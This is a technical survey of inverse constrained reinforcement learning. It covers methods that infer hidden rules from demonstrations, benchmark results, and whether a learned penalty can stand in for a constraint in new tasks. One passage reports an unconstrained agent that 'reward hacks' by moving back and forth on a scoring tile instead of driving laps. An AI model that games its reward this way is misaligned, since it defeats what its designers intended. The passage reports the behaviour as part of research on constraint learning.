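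The scale of the reward also matters. If the walker were three times as sensitive to differences between routes, the falls would be 3.00 and 0.05, and neither threshold would admit the spurious ban. The observer therefore needs to know both what the agent wants and how consistently it pursues it.

### A grid, and an obstacle on the floor

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid where simulated agents walked from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right and preferred short paths. The true rules forbade certain cells, certain moves and a certain type of ground. Given 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm recovered bans of all three kinds.

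The method missed the rule against moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading right would almost never make that move anyway, so forbidding it barely changes the likelihood of the demonstrations, just as a constraint that doesn't bind leaves the optimal solution unchanged.

False bans became rarer with more demonstrations and more common with lower thresholds. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model could match the record very closely even when many of its bans were false, so a close fit did not show that the learner had found the right rules.

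The second experiment used 16 volunteers, who walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into cells a foot square. They estimated the nominal reward from recordings of people crossing the same space when it was empty, so they didn't have to guess what the walkers wanted. Adding the obstacle is similar to the kind of event econometricians look for, which changes what is available without changing tastes.

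The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle of the floor. It didn't mark every cell the obstacle covered, but the cells it did mark made the others unlikely destinations. It also marked three clear cells. A lower threshold might have marked the rest of the obstacle, at the risk of marking more clear cells.

Newer work has the same problem. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) extends the greedy search to people with different, unknown preferences. The simulated data included ten paths by an agent who liked grass and ten by one who liked rocks, and neither could enter water. The algorithm correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked ordinary tiles that neither agent had reason to visit.

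A single slip causes the opposite error. If the walker takes route 1 once in a thousand walks, a ban on route 1 has a likelihood of zero and the algorithm can never add it. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this limitation, and also that their formula is exact only when each action has only one possible result. When chance affects the outcome, weighting paths by reward treats good luck as the agent's choice. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes later versions that avoid this by modelling the randomness of each action separately.

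### Constraints as neural networks

Checking bans one by one is impossible when a robot's position and speed vary continuously. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) replaces the list of bans with a neural network $\zeta(s, a)$, which scores each action in each state from 0 for forbidden to 1 for permitted. A path's score is the product of the scores of its steps, so one forbidden step rules out the whole path.

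Training alternates between two tasks. The learner finds a policy that earns as much reward as possible under the current scores, then adjusts the network in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \nabla \log \zeta(\xi_i) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi}\left[\nabla \log \zeta(\xi)\right].$$

The first term raises the scores of what the demonstrator did, and the second lowers the scores of what the learner's own policy $\pi$ does. The terms cancel where the demonstrator and $\pi$ behave alike.

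Suppose each of the three routes has a single score. At the start, the learner takes them with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, while the walker always takes route 2. Training pushes the logarithm of each score in proportion to the walker's share minus the learner's, which is −0.665, +0.755 and −0.090. The learner therefore closes route 1 much faster than route 3. But training keeps lowering route 3's score as long as the learner ever takes that route, so with enough training it would close too. Anwar and colleagues add a term that favours scores close to 1, which serves the same purpose as the greedy algorithm's threshold.

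In one experiment, an agent earned 3 points each time it drove onto a marked tile on a track. The demonstrator drove laps, as the designers intended. An unconstrained agent earned more by moving back and forth on one tile, an example of *reward hacking*. In two other experiments, simulated robots earned reward for covering distance, which was easier to do backwards, but a hidden rule stopped them from going more than 3 units back. In all three experiments, agents trained with the learned constraint performed about as well as the demonstrator. So did agents trained with a rival method, adapted from imitation learning, that adds $\log \zeta$ to the reward as a penalty.

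### A distribution over constraints

A network trained this way outputs a single constraint, even where the demonstrations barely distinguish it from others. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a distribution instead. For every state and action, their network outputs the two parameters of a *beta distribution*, a family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1. A narrow curve near 1 means the action is almost certainly permitted, and a wide curve means the learner is uncertain. The learner then trains a policy to respect constraints drawn from these curves, which makes the policy more cautious where the constraint is uncertain.

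This method was compared with earlier ones on five simulated robots and two motorway driving tasks. The table shows the percentage of test runs that broke the hidden rule.

| Task | Penalty added to reward | Neural constraint | Distribution over constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Ant | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 73 | 39 |
| Walker | 0 | 19 | 7 |
| Swimmer | 42 | 88 | 59 |
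| Driving, speed limit | 14 | 31 | 24 |
| Driving, minimum gap | 19 | 41 | 31 |

The distribution did better than the single neural constraint on six of the seven tasks, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Agents trained with the penalty method broke the driving rules least often, but they drove badly and frequently left the road. No method was reliably best, and some failure rates were very high even for rules as simple as "don't go past this point".

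The demonstrators in this benchmark were programs trained to obey a rule the researchers chose. They couldn't use human driving as the standard because nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers obey. The surrounding traffic came from recordings of German motorways. The recorded stretches had no speed limit, so the researchers set one at 40 metres per second, or 144 km/h. They had considered lower limits, but in many recordings the car was already exceeding them at the start.

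The benchmark also tested demonstrators who sometimes break the rule. As the share of demonstrations containing a violation rose from 20% to 80%, agents trained on them broke the rule more often. The neural version of maximum entropy was the most robust, though its performance fell sharply at 80%. The scores it assigns can approach zero but never reach it, so a single violation doesn't eliminate a constraint, whereas it does in the greedy algorithm.

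### Staying safe without inferring the rule

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, a method that doesn't try to recover the constraint. It builds on *Q-learning*, in which an agent estimates the total future reward it can expect after each action in each state.

A classifier scores how closely each state resembles those in the demonstrations. The agent earns the ordinary task reward in familiar states and mostly gets a penalty in unfamiliar ones. Training also lowers the estimated value of an unfamiliar state when it exceeds that of a comparable demonstrated state. The agent then has less reason to seek a large reward in states the demonstrator never visited, and if it does enter one, it can increase its expected reward by returning to familiar states.

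Papadopoulos and Vouros had a person demonstrate each of four simulated tasks 40 times using a keyboard. The table gives the average cost of violations in each task, with the average reward in brackets.

| Task | No constraint | Distribution over constraints | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal past hazards | 49.2 (27.5) | 63.0 (21.9) | 34.2 (5.3) | 0 (11.4) |
| Circle within boundaries | 392.2 (58.8) | 5.5 (26.3) | 29.3 (27.1) | 0 (24.3) |
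| Press buttons with a car | 299.3 (19.5) | 34.7 (−14.1) | 70.1 (−3.8) | 0 (14.1) |
| Push an object with a car | 245.4 (1.5) | 55.8 (−9.1) | 57.2 (−0.6) | 0 (7.5) |

SafeQIL reduced violations on every task, by 30% to 92% compared with an agent that ignored the constraint. Its results on the button task varied so much between three training runs that the average means little. The human demonstrator never broke a rule and still earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks. No learning method came close to the demonstrator except on the circling task.

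### Right behaviour, wrong constraint

Violation rates and rewards measure what an agent does after learning a constraint, so they are only indirect evidence about the constraint itself. If the learner closes route 1, an agent that always takes the best permitted route will take route 2. It will also take route 2 if the learner closes both route 1 and route 3, and it will score perfectly in both cases.

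In an appendix to their benchmark, Liu and colleagues compared learned constraints with the true ones on a 7-by-7 grid, using four different maps of forbidden cells. Three of the four methods produced policies that closely matched the expert's, but the maps they recovered were very different from the true ones and usually forbade too much. Some of the methods penalised the size of the constraint, but this had little effect.

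Such errors can show up when another agent uses the constraint. Anwar and colleagues took constraints learned from a four-legged robot and applied them to a simpler robot with a different task, and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. Both did as well as an expert with the constraint from Anwar and colleagues' own method. The rival method had matched theirs on the original robot, but with its constraint both new robots earned less reward than if they had ignored the rule. They never broke the rule, so the constraint probably forbade much more than it needed to.

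Zhang and colleagues note that inverse constrained reinforcement learning methods offer few theoretical guarantees of recovering the constraint accurately. Some researchers now measure the accuracy of the inferred constraint directly. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) checks it at thousands of sampled states, 27,000 in one experiment. This requires knowing the true constraint, so researchers can usually do it only for rules they imposed themselves.

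Even then, researchers have to decide what counts as the true constraint. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that inverse constraint learning recovers the states where failure has become inevitable, rather than those where it has already happened. A car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall hasn't crashed, but it can't stop in time, so no careful driver would let it reach that state. A learner that marks the state as forbidden has inferred correctly from the demonstrations, but it would score worse if researchers compared its answer with a map of the wall. The states where a crash is inevitable also depend on the car's brakes, so they can differ between two cars facing the same wall.

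### Rules about order and time

All the methods so far evaluate one state and action at a time, so they can't express a rule such as "stay away from the blue area until you have reached the green one", which forbids a spot early in the journey and permits it later. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) looks for such rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until".

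Their method is a game between two programs. The first searches for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that the second program's past behaviour breaks as often as possible. It uses a genetic algorithm, which starts from a population of simple formulas, swaps and alters their parts, and keeps those that score best, penalising longer formulas. The second program then learns to earn as much reward as it can under the new formula. After four or five rounds, the method keeps the formula that produced the policy closest to the demonstrator's actions.

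An advantage of this approach is that anyone can compare the learned rule with the true one. In one task, an agent had to stay away from red areas at all times and from blue areas until it reached a green one. Writing $d$ for the distance to the nearest area of each colour, $\square$ for "always" and $\mathcal{U}$ for "until", the two rules were

$$\text{true:} \quad \square\,(d_{\text{red}} > 0.2) \,\wedge\, (d_{\text{blue}} > 0.25 \ \ \mathcal{U} \ \ d_{\text{green}} < 0.08)$$

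$$\text{learned:} \quad (\square\, d_{\text{red}} > 0.205 \,\wedge\, d_{\text{blue}} > 0.267) \ \ \mathcal{U} \ \ d_{\text{green}} < 0.081$$

The method arranged the parts differently but found all three conditions, with distances very close to the true ones, from 20 demonstrations.

To test the formulas, Cho and colleagues took paths that obeyed a learned rule and counted how many broke the true one. The share was 1.3% for this example and 18.5% for a rule about visiting three colours in order. It averaged 7.8% across four tasks, with one example from each. This tests the constraint much more directly than an ordinary violation rate, but it detects only rules that are too lenient. A formula that forbade nearly everything would pass, so the reward also matters. On average, agents following the learned formulas earned 86% as much reward as the expert.

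The ordinary violation rate was much higher on one of the tasks, in which a robot gripper pushes a peg into a shallow hole. The demonstrations used holes tilted by up to 10 degrees. When Cho and colleagues trained new policies for holes tilted by 45 or 90 degrees, 63.3% of the runs broke the true rule. They attribute this partly to the measure, which counts a run as a failure if it breaks the rule for even one step, and partly to the policy training, which let the robot break the learned rule for enough reward. The violation rate is therefore an imperfect measure of whether the learner inferred the right rule, because a robot can break a correctly inferred rule or behave perfectly under a wrong one.

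## Constraint or penalty: what carries over to new situations

A learner can represent a prohibition as a constraint or as a negative reward. The walker's refusals to enter the park are consistent with either, but the two can lead to very different behaviour when the task, the surroundings or the rule changes.

### When a penalty does the same job

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the two forms are sometimes interchangeable. Their agent solves

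$$\max_\rho \ \langle \rho, r \rangle - f(\rho) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle \rho, c \rangle \le \epsilon,$$

which is the constrained problem from the start of this report with one extra term. The function $f$ is a *regularizer*, which charges the agent for some patterns of behaviour. The usual choice is negative entropy, which charges it for being predictable and produces the roughly optimal agent of the maximum-entropy model. Under two conditions, the agent behaves exactly like an unconstrained agent with the reward

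$$r(s, a) - \lambda^* c(s, a),$$

where $\lambda^*$ is the constraint's multiplier, or shadow price. If the agent has to pay exactly that price for each unit of cost, it has no reason to go past the limit or to stop short of it.

Suppose someone works either at home or at the office each day, and her employer lets her work at home on at most three days in four, on average.

One condition, known as *Slater's condition*, is that the agent can meet every limit with room to spare. The worker can do this by staying at home on half of her days, for example. Without this condition, there may be no finite multiplier. If her employer banned working from home altogether, she could meet the limit only by never staying at home, which leaves no room to spare. But an agent with an entropy term gives every option some probability, so no finite penalty would keep her from ever staying at home. If a day at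 home is worth 2 more than a day at the office, a penalty of 10 would still leave her at home about one day in 3,000.

The other condition is that $f$ is strictly convex, so a mixture of two different behaviours always carries a smaller charge than the average of their separate charges. The agent then has only one best behaviour. Much of reinforcement learning leaves $f$ out, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show what goes wrong without it. Suppose a day at home is worth 1 and a day at the office 0, and the constrained worker stays at home exactly three days in four. The multiplier is 1, and subtracting it from the value of a day at home makes both places worth 0, so every mixture is equally good, including staying at home every day. She would always go to the office if the penalty were slightly higher and always stay at home if it were slightly lower, so no size of penalty makes three days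 in four her only best choice.

For a perfect optimizer, a penalty can imitate a complete ban much more easily than a limit on an average. Any penalty above 1 keeps her at the office every day, so the penalty only has to be large enough. To imitate a limit on an average, it has to be exactly right.

### A limit that hides the reward

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a similar example to show what an observer can learn about the reward. There is one state and two actions, and the agent may take the better action with probability at most 3/4. In the worker's terms, a day at home is now worth 2, a day at the office is still worth 0, and $f$ is negative entropy. If $p$ is the share of days she spends at home, she maximizes

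$$2p - p \ln p - (1 - p)\ln(1 - p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p \le 3/4.$$

Without the limit, she would choose the $p$ at which $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 2$, which is 0.88. The limit stops her at 0.75, where $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln 3$, or about 1.10. Staying at home slightly more often would gain her $2 - 1.10 = 0.90$ per extra day, which is the multiplier. An unconstrained worker who valued a day at home at 1.10 would also stay at home three days in four.

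Raising the value of a day at home to 3, or to 30, doesn't change her behaviour, because she is already at the limit. An observer who knows about the limit can therefore infer only that a day at home is worth at least 1.10 more to her than a day at the office. An observer who doesn't know about it will wrongly infer that the difference is exactly 1.10.

His mistake matters only when something changes. Suppose one learner stores the true reward and the limit separately, and is told when the limit changes. Another stores the true reward minus a fixed penalty of 0.90. The table shows how often each would predict that she stays at home.

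| Value of a day at home | Limit | Reward and limit | Reward minus 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3/4 | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 3/4 | 75% | 96% |
| 1 | 3/4 | 73% | 52% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | none | 88% | 75% |

The penalty is right only in the first row, where the learner found it. In the second row, home is more attractive and the penalty is too small to keep her within the limit; the correct multiplier is 2.90. In the third, home is less attractive and the correct multiplier is 0, so the penalty makes her go to the office on days when she was free to stay at home.

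### Deposits and refunds

Even without a hidden limit, several rewards can produce the same behaviour. *Potential shaping* turns one such reward into another. Choose any number $\eta(s)$ for each state and replace the reward with

$$r(s, a) + \eta(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\eta(s')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows. Along any path, what the agent pays on entering a state cancels what it receives on leaving it, and only $\eta(s_0)$ remains, the number for the state where it started. Every policy gains the same amount, so the best one stays the same. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed this in 1999.

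Suppose drivers pay a deposit of 4.50 when they enter a tunnel and get back 5 when they leave, one step later. If $\gamma = 0.9$, the refund is worth exactly 4.50 on entry, so the scheme never affects anyone's route. This is potential shaping with $\eta = 5$ in the tunnel and 0 everywhere else. An observer watching the traffic can't tell whether drivers' rewards include the deposit.

Now the city reroutes the riverside road so that it joins the tunnel halfway along. Drivers pay the deposit only when they turn in at the main entrance, so those who follow the river pay nothing and still collect 5 on the way out. A learner that had inferred the reward that includes the deposit would now send its cars on detours to collect refunds.

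Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe all the rewards that fit an agent's behaviour. With an entropy term of weight 1 and one constraint, they are the rewards of the form

$$r(s, a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s) + \eta(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\eta(s')\right] + \lambda\, c(s, a), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where the last term appears only if the agent is at the limit. Earlier researchers had shown that, in the maximum-entropy model without constraints, an observer can recover the reward up to potential shaping. A binding constraint adds another unknown, because the observer can raise the reward for anything the constraint limits and the agent will do the same as before.

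That earlier result also depends on entropy regularization, which makes the agent take every action occasionally. Under some other regularizers, the agent never takes certain actions, and any lower reward for those actions fits its behaviour equally well.

### What a reward needs in order to carry over

Inverse reinforcement learning owes much of its appeal to the idea that a reward is the most succinct and transferable description of a task, since it doesn't depend on how the environment responds to actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how much a learner has to recover for this to be true. They say that learning carries over to a new situation if every reward the learner might have inferred leads to the same behaviour there. They assume that:

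- Slater's condition holds and $f$ is strictly convex, as before.
- The expert is exactly optimal for some reward among the learner's candidates.
- The regularizer is smooth and becomes infinitely steep as the frequency of any action approaches zero, so that the agent takes every action sometimes. Entropy has this property.

The learner also knows the expert's exact behaviour, the constraint costs, the limits and the environment the expert acted in. Under these assumptions, learning carries over to all small changes in how the environment works and all changes in the limits if and only if every inferred reward equals the true one plus a constant.

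Adding a constant to the reward does no harm because it changes every policy's total reward by the same amount. No other change is harmless in general. If someone relaxes the limits until none of them binds, the learner will predict the wrong behaviour unless its reward is right up to potential shaping. But which changes count as potential shaping depends on where each action leads, as the tunnel showed. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct two environments, both arbitrarily close to the original, in which constants are the only changes that are harmless in both.

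This standard is demanding because it covers every small change at once. A reward that fails it may still work in the particular new situation someone cares about. But if the learner considers every possible reward and there is more than one state, it always fails the standard, however much data it has from one expert in one environment.

The remedy is for the learner to consider fewer rewards. It can recover the true reward exactly if no nonzero combination of its candidate features equals a combination of potential shaping and constraint costs. This is simple to check, but only for someone who already knows the constraint and how the environment works.

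Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on a grid of 36 cells, where the expert earned rewards in two cells and could spend only a small share of its time in each of two restricted areas. Some learners took these limits into account and others did not. Some considered rewards only on the 20 edge cells, which satisfies the condition, and others on every cell. The table shows how far each learner's behaviour was from the expert's, on a scale from 0 to 2.

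| Learner | Candidate rewards | Limits in force | Limits lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the limits | edge cells | less than 0.001 | less than 0.001 |
| Knew the limits | all cells | less than 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Ignored the limits | edge cells | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Ignored the limits | all cells | 0.009 | 0.28 |

The last learner could imitate the expert almost perfectly while the limits applied, because it had enough freedom to build them into the reward as penalties. It was the furthest from the expert once the limits were gone, because it kept avoiding areas it was now free to enter. The third learner had only the edge cells to work with, so it couldn't build in the penalties properly and did poorly from the start. All four learned from the expert's exact behaviour, so more data would not have helped.

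### A detour that stops being worth it

The survey by Liu and colleagues has a simpler example, in which the rule doesn't change but the rewards do. The shortest path to a goal earns 10 and passes through a certain state. The second shortest earns 9 and avoids it. The expert always takes the second path. The learner knows both rewards and can explain the expert's choice either by forbidding the state or by attaching a penalty of more than 1 to it, say 1.5.

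In a new environment, the shortest path still earns 10 but the detour earns only 8. If the state is forbidden, the agent still takes the detour. If it instead carries the penalty, the shortest path is worth 8.5, so the agent goes through the state that the expert avoided. Liu and colleagues conclude that the constraint holds whatever the rewards and dynamics are, while the effect of the penalty depends on both.

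A constraint is also more compact than a penalty, because banning a state doesn't require choosing a number for how bad it is. The expert's behaviour gives only a lower bound on the size of the penalty.

But the example doesn't show that penalties have to fail, because it relies on a penalty that was barely large enough in the old environment. A learner that had chosen a penalty of 100 would have taken the detour in both environments, and would break the rule only if a detour reduced its reward by more than 100. Since the rule in the example is a ban, making the penalty too large does no harm.

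The example also assumes that the expert's rule is a ban. Suppose the state is a bus lane, which the expert avoids because of the fine but would use if she had a badly injured passenger. A learner that had stored the rule as a ban would wait in traffic, while one that had stored a penalty of about the right size would use the lane, as she would. Each form carries over well when it matches the expert's rule, but the two are indistinguishable in the original environment.

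An inferred constraint can also depend on the dynamics. If a learner infers a minimum safe distance from a wall by observing careful drivers, the same constraint applied to a car with weaker brakes will permit states from which the car can't stop in time.

### One penalty for several tasks

When people follow the same rule in different tasks, there may be no single penalty that explains the rule in all of them, even if the learner knows each task's reward. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*.

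Their proof uses one state and two actions again, with no regularizer. Suppose the worker may spend at most half of her days at home and at most half at the office, so she has to split them evenly. In one task, a day in either place is worth 1. In another, a day at home is worth 1 and a day at the office 0. The learner wants to add the same number $\hat{c}$ to the reward for each place in both tasks, so that an even split is the best she can do. An even split is optimal only if both places are equally good, because otherwise she would always choose the better one. This requires

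$$1 + \hat{c}(\text{home}) = 1 + \hat{c}(\text{office}) \quad \text{and} \quad 1 + \hat{c}(\text{home}) = 0 + \hat{c}(\text{office}).$$

The first equation makes the two penalties equal and the second makes them differ by 1, so no $\hat{c}$ satisfies both.

The same example shows that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can be unsafe with only one task. Any reward that makes an even split optimal must be equal for both places, so staying at home every day is also optimal, even though it breaks the limit. An entropy term would solve this, since an agent rewarded for being unpredictable would split its days evenly between two equally good options. It wouldn't solve the problem with two tasks, because the two equations would stay the same.

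Kim and colleagues reply in a footnote that the result doesn't apply to their method because it scales the learned constraint differently for each task. For example, if a day at home has a cost of 1 and a day at the office has a cost of 0, the same costs can make the two places equally good in both tasks when they are multiplied by 0 in the first task and by 1 in the second.

This does escape the result, but a single cost isn't always enough. Suppose that in a third task the office is worth 1 and home 0. To make the two places equal, the learner would have to multiply the cost of staying at home by −1, but multipliers can't be negative. It needs a second cost, for days at the office, with its own multiplier, which is reasonable because the worker has two limits.

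Anyone who gives this reply also concedes that a fixed penalty doesn't carry over. To find the multiplier for a new task, the learner has to compare its own behaviour with a limit, raising the multiplier when it exceeds the limit and lowering it when it is below it, which is a standard way of enforcing a constraint. So Kim and colleagues' learner takes a constraint to the new task and turns it into a penalty of the right size there.

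The impossibility result matters most for limits on averages, like the worker's. If the constraint is a ban and the agent optimizes perfectly, one large enough penalty can work for many tasks. A household robot could use the same penalty for breaking plates whether it was making toast or washing up.

Lindner and colleagues also tested how well penalties carry over. They used grids with 20 possible goals and limits on how often the agent could visit 10 of the cells, and they adapted inverse reinforcement learning in three ways. The first version averaged the rewards it inferred from separate demonstrations, the second inferred a shared penalty along with a reward for each demonstration, and the third was given the true rewards and inferred only the shared penalty. None of them learned to stay within the limits, even in the training environment. The proof would lead us to expect this failure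 even when the true rewards are known.

In a driving simulator, the demonstrators turned left or right at a junction, and the learner then had to drive straight on. The policies learned through inverse reinforcement learning mostly avoided crashes, which the reward already penalised, but ignored rules that conflicted with the reward, such as speed limits and keeping a distance from other cars. When Lindner and colleagues combined the learned penalty with a new reward, the policies broke the rules substantially more often. The researchers think this is probably because the penalty was no longer the right size. Their method, which keeps to mixtures of behaviour that the demonstrators have shown to be safe, still followed the rules after the same change.

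### Learning a penalty and reusing it as a constraint

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a learner doesn't need special methods to find the constraint in the first place. Inverse constraint learning usually involves three nested problems. The learner searches for a constraint, for the multiplier that enforces it, and for the best policy given both. Hugessen and colleagues point out that the multiplier and the constraint only ever appear as a product. If the learner may multiply any candidate cost by any positive number and still have a candidate, it can search for the product directly:

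$$\max_c \min_\pi \ J(\pi_E, r - c) - J(\pi, r - c),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $J(\pi, r - c)$ is the total that policy $\pi$ earns when the reward is $r - c$. This is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known. It rules out the common practice of scoring each action between 0 and 1, because doubling such a score can take it out of the range.

They made three changes to a standard algorithm:

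- Training pushes the cost of whatever the expert did towards zero, since the expert's behaviour was permitted.
- The learner estimates future reward and future cost with separate networks, because the reward stays fixed during training while the cost keeps changing.
- From time to time, the learner resets the last layer of a network, so that what it learned before it knew the cost doesn't hold it back.

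Hugessen and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots from the benchmark by Liu, Luo and colleagues, most of which had to stay on one side of a line. They compared it with the neural constraint method of Anwar and colleagues, which solves all three problems, and with the older method that adds a penalty to the reward. They measured how often a run broke the rule and how much reward the robot earned before the first violation.

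Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, with the learned costs clipped to a fixed range, already broke the rule less often than the neural constraint. With all three changes, it also earned more reward, and the difference was statistically significant on all four summary measures. Most of the improvement came from keeping the expert's costs near zero. The other two changes helped only slightly, and only in combination.

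The older penalty method had done badly in earlier work when some demonstrations broke the rule, which seemed to be a reason to prefer explicit constraints. Hugessen and colleagues repeated that test on the half-cheetah, with violations in 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations. The older method earned no reward before its first violation. Their own method and the neural constraint both kept violations close to zero. Their method earned more reward than the neural constraint, but the difference was statistically significant only with violations in 20% of the demonstrations.

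These results support the claim that inverse reinforcement learning can match a method that handles constraints explicitly, but not that it is better. Results varied widely across the five training runs, and on two of the robots the two methods performed too similarly to tell which was better. The two methods also used different reinforcement learning algorithms to train their policies. When Hugessen and colleagues rebuilt the neural constraint method with their own algorithm, it did worse than the published version, so they compared their method with the published version. They acknowledge that they can't conclude inverse reinforcement learning is better in every case.

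The tests also used each learned cost on the task it came from, where a penalty and a constraint should give similar results. For new tasks, Hugessen and colleagues rely on the argument that a cost learned as a penalty is the same, up to a constant factor, as the one an explicit constraint method would learn. A learner could therefore take it to a new task, treat it as a constraint and find a new multiplier there. They conclude that learning the cost as a penalty loses nothing.

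Liu and colleagues doubt that this is any simpler. Inverse reinforcement learning recovers the reward with the penalty already subtracted, and they argue that extracting the constraint requires finding the old multiplier, which is as hard as solving the original constrained problem. This objection seems too strong when the learner knows the reward, because it can then remove the reward to isolate the penalty, $\lambda^* c$. It doesn't need to separate $\lambda^*$ from $c$, since limiting $c$ to $\epsilon$ is the same as limiting $\lambda^* c$ to $\lambda^* \epsilon$. If the expert was at the limit, the expert's total penalty gives the value of $\lambda^* \epsilon$. If the constraint didn't bind, $\lambda^*$ is zero and there is nothing to reuse, but the expert's behaviour would also give no evidence of the constraint to a method that tried to learn it explicitly.

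Potential shaping is a more serious obstacle. What remains after the subtraction may include shaping terms as well as the cost. In the original environment, these terms add the same amount to every policy's total, including the expert's, so the limit shifts by that amount and the constraint is unaffected. In an environment that works differently, they no longer cancel, and the learner may forbid harmless behaviour or permit what the expert would never have done. Pushing the expert's costs towards zero removes some of this ambiguity, but only along the paths that the expert took. Methods that learn the constraint explicitly can have the same problem, since they also evaluate a cost by the totals it produces in one environment.

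## How many tasks and agents are needed

The walker will never take the 40-minute path over the hill on her way home, so no number of walks home can show that it is permitted. A single visit to a friend who lives on the hill can show this. New destinations also provide evidence of what is forbidden. The walker has no reason to enter a certain alley on her way home, but if it is on the quickest route to the swimming pool and she goes round it, the observer has a reason to suspect a rule about the alley.

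Repeating one task provides little of either kind of evidence. Shah and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations by the same two kinds of agent on a small grid. With only one demonstration, their algorithm wrongly marked many permitted cells as forbidden. More demonstrations reduced this error at first, but then it levelled off.

### A game between two players

Kim and colleagues treat constraint learning as a game between two programs, a *policy player* that chooses how to behave and a *constraint player* that chooses what to forbid. For one task with a known reward $r$, the game is

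$$\max_{c}\ \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \min_{\pi}\ J(\pi_E, r - \lambda c) - J(\pi, r - \lambda c),$$

where, as before, $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $J(\pi, f)$ is the total that policy $\pi$ collects when $f$ scores each step. This is the game that Hugessen and colleagues simplified by merging $\lambda$ and $c$. It runs as follows:

1. Start with any candidate constraint.
2. The policy player finds the behaviour that earns the most reward without incurring more cost than the expert does under that candidate.
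3. The constraint player looks at all the policies so far and moves towards the constraint that charges them most heavily relative to the expert.
4. After many rounds, keep the candidate that does best on demonstrations set aside for checking.

In the kitchen, the policy player first shoves the plates off the counter because that is quickest. The guest lifted the plates, so the constraint player penalizes shoving, and the policy player switches to lifting. The learner now behaves as the guest did, whether or not its constraint also forbids waiting.

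Kim and colleagues' guarantee allows for this, because it is about behaviour. They prove that at least one of the candidates leads to a policy $\pi$ with

$$J(\pi, c^*) - J(\pi_E, c^*) \le \kappa T \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi, r) \ge J(\pi_E, r),$$

where $c^*$ is the true constraint, $T$ is the length of the task, and $\kappa$ measures how much worse the constraint player did than it would have done with the best fixed constraint. With enough rounds $\kappa$ approaches zero, so the learner earns at least as much as the expert and is almost as safe. The true constraint must be among the candidates. The expert doesn't have to be optimal.

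The guarantee covers only the task that the expert demonstrated. For $K$ tasks, Kim and colleagues add up the games but require a single constraint for all of them:

$$\max_{c}\ \min_{\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_K}\ \max_{\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_K \ge 0}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[ J(\pi_{E,k}, r_k) - J(\pi_k, r_k) + \lambda_k \big( J(\pi_k, c) - J(\pi_{E,k}, c) \big) \Big].$$

For each task, the first difference is how far the learner's reward falls short of the expert's, and the second is how much more cost the learner incurs. Each task has its own reward, policy and multiplier. Suppose the guest's second task is to let a cake cool, and she waits. A constraint that forbids waiting now assigns cost to the expert as well as the learner, so the constraint player gains less by choosing it.

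### Finding the line between permitted and forbidden

Kim and colleagues also ask when the experts' behaviour determines the constraint itself. A small example shows the idea. Each day an employee can work at home, in a café or at the office, and a hidden rule says that she may not spend more days at home than at the office. Two employees value the three places differently:

| | Home | Café | Office | What she does under the rule |
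|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 2 | 6 | half her days at home, half at the office |
| Ben | 10 | 9 | 2 | every day in the café |

Anna and Ben would each stay at home every day if nothing prevented it. Both must therefore be exactly at the limit, because anyone with room to spare would have spent a little more time at home. On a graph with the share of days at home on the horizontal axis and the share in the café on the vertical axis, Anna is at (0.5, 0) and Ben is at (0, 1). Any remaining days are spent at the office. If there is only one limit and it is a straight line, it must pass through these two points. The forbidden side is the one that contains "always at home".

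Anna's choice alone would not have been enough to identify the constraint, because it also fits a rule that nobody may spend more than half their days at home. Ben's choice excludes that rule, since under it he would have split his time between home and the café.

The general result is a lemma about a problem with $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions. It asks for $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$ different optimal experts, each exactly at the limit, none of whose behaviour is a mixture of the others'. It also excludes experts at the edge of what is physically possible. Since all the experts incur the same cost, the cost vector must satisfy

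$$\langle \rho_i - \rho_j,\ c \rangle = 0$$

for every pair of experts $i$ and $j$, where $\rho_i$ is the occupancy measure of expert $i$. According to the lemma, only the true cost does so, up to its scale.

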